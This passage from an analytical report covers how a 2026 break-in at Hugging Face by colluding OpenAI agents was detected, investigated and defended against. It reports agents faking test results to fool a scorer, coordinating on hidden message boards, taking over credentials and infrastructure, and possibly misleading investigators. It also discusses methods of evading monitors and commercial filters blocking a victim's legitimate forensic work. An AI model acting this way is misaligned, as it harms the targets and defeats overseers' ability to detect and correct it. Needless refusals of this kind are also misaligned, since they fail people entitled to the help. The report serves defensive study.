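Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because some sandboxes restarted. In at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), agents faked the reported result of some command. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind, and could not rule out subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The case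 is therefore weak evidence of what the records would look like if agents had tried to hide from investigators.

Reading the records was harder than finding them. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents. This used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or roughly $300 for each of the approximately 1,300 transcripts. The AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled the investigators on purpose.

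### Whether an unauthorised deployment could stay hidden

Two months before the break-in, METR published a study of whether AI models could start running copies of themselves inside an AI company without permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge. The study covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR had access to their most capable internal models. It concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment.

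An AI agent might seek more computing power without being hostile to people. Wiblin (2026) explains that companies train models to be persistent, and that a model might do so simply to finish a difficult task. Employees often let an agent use their permissions, which can include starting jobs on cloud computers. At Anthropic and OpenAI, however, two people have to approve access to a model's weights.

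METR rated the models' chances of staying hidden much lower. METR's David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic imagining how a hostile version of its model Claude might act. He thought Anthropic might well miss any single action, but that a model would need many to achieve anything important. He expected the company to catch it within days, or weeks at most.

The slip formula gives the same pattern. Suppose, with invented figures, each action has a 1% chance of attracting attention and the model takes 50 actions a day. The model then has a 61% chance of going unnoticed for the first day, but only a 3% chance of going unnoticed for the first week.

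Models also had poor judgement about secrecy. Rein wrote descriptions of 16 effective and 16 ineffective ways to act against Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. In other tests, agents drew attention to themselves by disguising commands conspicuously or giving nonsensical excuses. This contradicts the protection argument's claim that software never forgets procedure, since an agent has to know good procedure before it can follow it consistently. But the study covers models from early 2026, and METR intended to repeat it later that year because models were improving so fast.

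OpenAI's experience fits Rein's forecast only if "caught" means "noticed." The first message asking other agents for help dates from May 12, and an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board about two weeks later. OpenAI did not shut down the agents' communication for good until July 20, 69 days after that first message. Rein was estimating how long a model could act against Anthropic in secret, so OpenAI's delay doesn't refute him. It does suggest that such forecasts should give separate times for detection and for an effective response.

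### What each observer can see

At most companies, no single observer has as much information as OpenAI had. The table lists the main vantage points and what happens to each when an operator downloads a model's weights and runs it privately.

| Observer | What it can normally see | Effect of downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Instructions, replies, many of the agent's commands, and the customer's account | It sees nothing |
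| Cloud host | Rented machines, hours of use, network traffic and billing, but usually not the content of the work | It may see the machines that run the model, unless the operator owns them |
| Target | Requests, logins and commands on its own systems | It sees the same activity, but no provider can tell it whose account was responsible |
| Payment and identity services | Names, cards, documents and transfers | They lose the payments for the model, but may still see payments for hardware and servers |

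The cloud host therefore becomes more important as attackers move to private models. But a host learns very little from seeing graphics processors run day and night, because legitimate customers use them the same way. Reading customers' data would reveal more, but it would seriously invade their privacy. Hosts may also know little about who their customers are. The main identity check for an ordinary account is usually whether the payment card works, although business customers may have to give registration details.

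In the Hugging Face case, some of the most useful records came from a host. The agents ran part of the attack from a rented code sandbox outside OpenAI, and Hugging Face used the sandbox's logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the agents also used four accounts on four services run by other companies: one for relaying traffic and staging the attack, one for storage, and two that they only read from. The company that stored the files could not have seen the break-in and would have had little reason to suspect one.

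Downloadable weights helped the defenders too. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. The blocks were false alarms that hindered a victim during an emergency, and a provider would not see that harm in its own statistics on blocked misuse.

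### Why a divided task is hard to recognise

Security staff scan networks, test passwords and summarise files every day. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, argues in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that the purpose of GTG-1002's campaign was visible only in the order of such steps. Coverage of the target grew wider, access grew deeper and the stolen data became more organised. A filter that checks each request separately cannot detect this progression.

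Irregular adds that an operator can spread the work over several providers, so that none of them receives the whole sequence. In the earlier example of the rare command, 2,000 malicious sessions together gave a typical ratio of about 2,500 to 1. If the operator divides those sessions equally among ten accounts, the typical evidence against each account is only about 2.2 to 1, and no provider would close an account on evidence that weak. An analyst who knew that all ten accounts belonged together could multiply their ratios and recover the 2,500 to 1.

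To link accounts, a provider can look for payment cards, targets, files or unusual phrases that appear in more than one of them. It also has to avoid linking innocent customers to each other. Two consultants at the same security company might test the same client with the same harness, and their accounts would look as closely related as those of two members of a criminal group. Comparing accounts also affects privacy, because the provider has to keep records of all of them, including those of millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

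If copies of one model behave alike, a target that gets little AI traffic can use this shared behavior to link several attacks. The same behavior is nearly useless to the model's provider, because it appears whenever any customer uses the model. The provider has to look for what differs between customers, such as their instructions, tools and targets.

The OpenAI agents show how similarly copies of a model can behave and why that similarity is hard to measure. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. But these agents had read the same messages, so they were not 533 independent examples of how the model behaves. At least one agent refused to join. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of the investigation posted on LessWrong, reports that this agent recognised the activity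 as malicious and decided to stay out of it.

Agents created several message boards, which is better evidence of a shared habit. One appeared about five hours before the main board, in a different part of the package store, and others had existed since May. In Wijk's terms, separate cells had found the same idea and carried it out differently. OpenAI thinks agents learned the habit in training, where cooperating with other agents had sometimes earned a reward. A defender who knew of the habit could have expected a new board after the store was rebuilt, but searching for the old kind of message would have missed it because the new board stored its messages differently.

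### Monitoring every run

After the break-in, OpenAI expanded its use of one AI model to read another's reasoning and actions and report signs of misconduct. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* reports that by October 2026, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the company was monitoring every evaluation and every training run that used reinforcement learning (training by reward).

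OpenAI's main evidence for this measure is its claim that the new monitoring would have raised the alarm before the breach. It also used records of the incident to test the review system it offers customers, and found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both assessments concern an attack that OpenAI had already studied closely, and monitors usually do better on known kinds of misconduct than on new ones. Outside testers have also found gaps in companies' monitoring, and some models have evaded it in tests.

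The rules for responding may matter more than the extra monitoring. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, responders had found the message board but let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would probably have led OpenAI to interrupt the agents then, two weeks before they reached Hugging Face, without any extra monitoring.

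A rule that favours stopping makes false alarms disruptive. Suppose OpenAI runs 50,000 agents in a test, and a monitor flags 90% of those that misbehave and 0.1% of the others (these rates are invented). If 1,200 agents misbehave by joining a message board, about 96% of the alarms are true. On an ordinary day with only five misbehaving agents, about 8% are true. If staff spend half an hour on each of the 50 false alarms that day, they need 25 hours to check them all. They may start to assume that the next alarm is also false, as Axelsson feared.

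Monitoring also requires a definition of misconduct. OpenAI notes that most of the cheating it finds consists of looking up answers on public websites or in a program's earlier versions, and that it sometimes wants agents to take clever shortcuts. A strict monitor would keep interrupting useful work, but a lenient one might ignore the early steps of an attack, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face also began by looking for answers.

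Monitoring test runs raises few privacy concerns, because most of the material comes from the company's own models. Monitoring customers the same way would mean having a machine read their work and sometimes showing it to staff. A hospital or law firm might then prefer to run an open model privately, where the provider couldn't monitor its use at all.

### Decoys

OpenAI is also adding decoys to its research systems. Details of the break-in suggest that decoys could work well against agents of this kind. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the agent was mapping out what it could do, and an agent that explores widely is more likely to touch a decoy. The agents also collected exposed credentials and tested whether they worked. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. If one of those credentials had been a fake that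 set off an alarm when used, Hugging Face could have been alerted roughly a day before the agents ran their first command on its servers.

The experiments with web applications support this, since well-placed decoys prevented most of the break-ins. Decoys also intrude little on privacy, because they record only the people and programs that use them. They produce some false alarms, because security researchers test leaked credentials too, and an honest agent may try a password it finds while doing its job. As agents get better at recognising decoys, defenders will have to keep changing them.

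A decoy can also contain text meant to confuse or stop an attacking agent. This is harder than raising an alarm because the defender has to guess where an unknown agent will look and what will affect it, and may get only one brief contact. Developers weaken this defence when they train their models to ignore hidden instructions, which they do mainly to protect honest users.

### Identifiers for agents

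Hugging Face could describe in detail the agents that attacked it, but could not say whose they were. One proposed remedy is an agent identifier, a credential that shows websites and other services which company or person is responsible for an agent. Payment companies could require one from any agent that opens an account or moves more than a certain amount of money, and cloud hosts could require one before renting out powerful hardware.

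Such a rule would not have identified OpenAI's agents reliably. They used other people's credentials and sent traffic through other people's accounts, so an identifier might have been missing or pointed to an innocent user. Silk Road 2.0 and Incognito were exposed by records in their operators' own names, but a stolen identity leads investigators to the wrong person, at least at first.

Identifiers could still help by making legitimate agents easier to rule out. If 95% of legitimate agents carried one and no malicious agents did, the lack of an identifier would multiply the odds that an agent was malicious by 20. If only half of legitimate agents carried one, the odds would only double. The benefit therefore depends on nearly everyone taking part, and services outside the reach of major companies and governments, such as decentralised cryptocurrency exchanges, have little reason to.

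Much of the harm from a permanent identifier would fall on ordinary users, because websites could use it to follow a person's agent from one site to the next, as advertisers do with browser cookies. If it also named the model, malicious websites could simply read what Lugoloobi and colleagues worried they could work out from an agent's clicks. An identifier that proves only that some registered party is responsible, and reveals the name only to a court, would avoid most of these problems, but it would be slower to use during an attack that lasts six hours.

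### Sharing incident data

The companies connected the two halves of the Hugging Face case by comparing a few details. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account where its agents had stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. Its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. Any one of these matches might have had an innocent explanation, but together they left little doubt that the two halves were connected.

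The comparison might have been possible earlier. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The announcement listed no server or account names for OpenAI to look for in its records, and it is unclear whether Hugging Face had found any by then. If it had, publishing them might have saved OpenAI three days, including July 19, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

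Details of this kind are easy to share because they contain almost nothing about customers, but full logs are more sensitive. Hugging Face was glad that its analysis on a private model kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, from leaving its systems. A sensible arrangement would let companies immediately exchange server names, file fingerprints and stolen credentials in a protected form, and keep the full records for investigators who have a reason to see them. However, sharing one company's false alarm about an account can lead several others to close it.

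Faster exchange would not explain why the agents attacked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed that AI companies log all incidents in which their agents misbehave and open the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. The July investigation shows both the value and the difficulty of doing this. Outsiders read more than a thousand full transcripts, far more than Anthropic has let anyone see of GTG-1002. But OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could cover, and let them publish only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to be as independent as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary.

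### After the alarm

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could act quickly because it controlled almost everything involved. It blocked the test, cut its research sandboxes off from the package store, shut down the models and locked away their weights. Nobody could do this to a criminal group that runs a downloaded model on rented machines in several countries. A host can suspend an account or slow down its processors, an internet provider can discard traffic to a command server, and a court can authorise the police to seize equipment, but each of these affects only part of the operation. Wider measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, would also disrupt hospitals and businesses that use the same machines.

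Defenders need to know more exactly which accounts and machines belong to the operation when they take narrower action. Linking them therefore remains useful after the first alarm, because it can let defenders decide what to do about 20 accounts rather than a whole data centre. But linking takes time, and the agents at Hugging Face gained administrator access in only half a day.

Measures that work before anyone notices an attack are therefore more useful against fast agents than against slower human intruders. Providers can reserve their most capable hacking models for vetted defenders, and organisations can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software. Restricting access doesn't affect models whose weights people have already downloaded. Repairing flaws helps only where staff can install the patches, and a hospital can't switch off its medical systems every time a new one appears.
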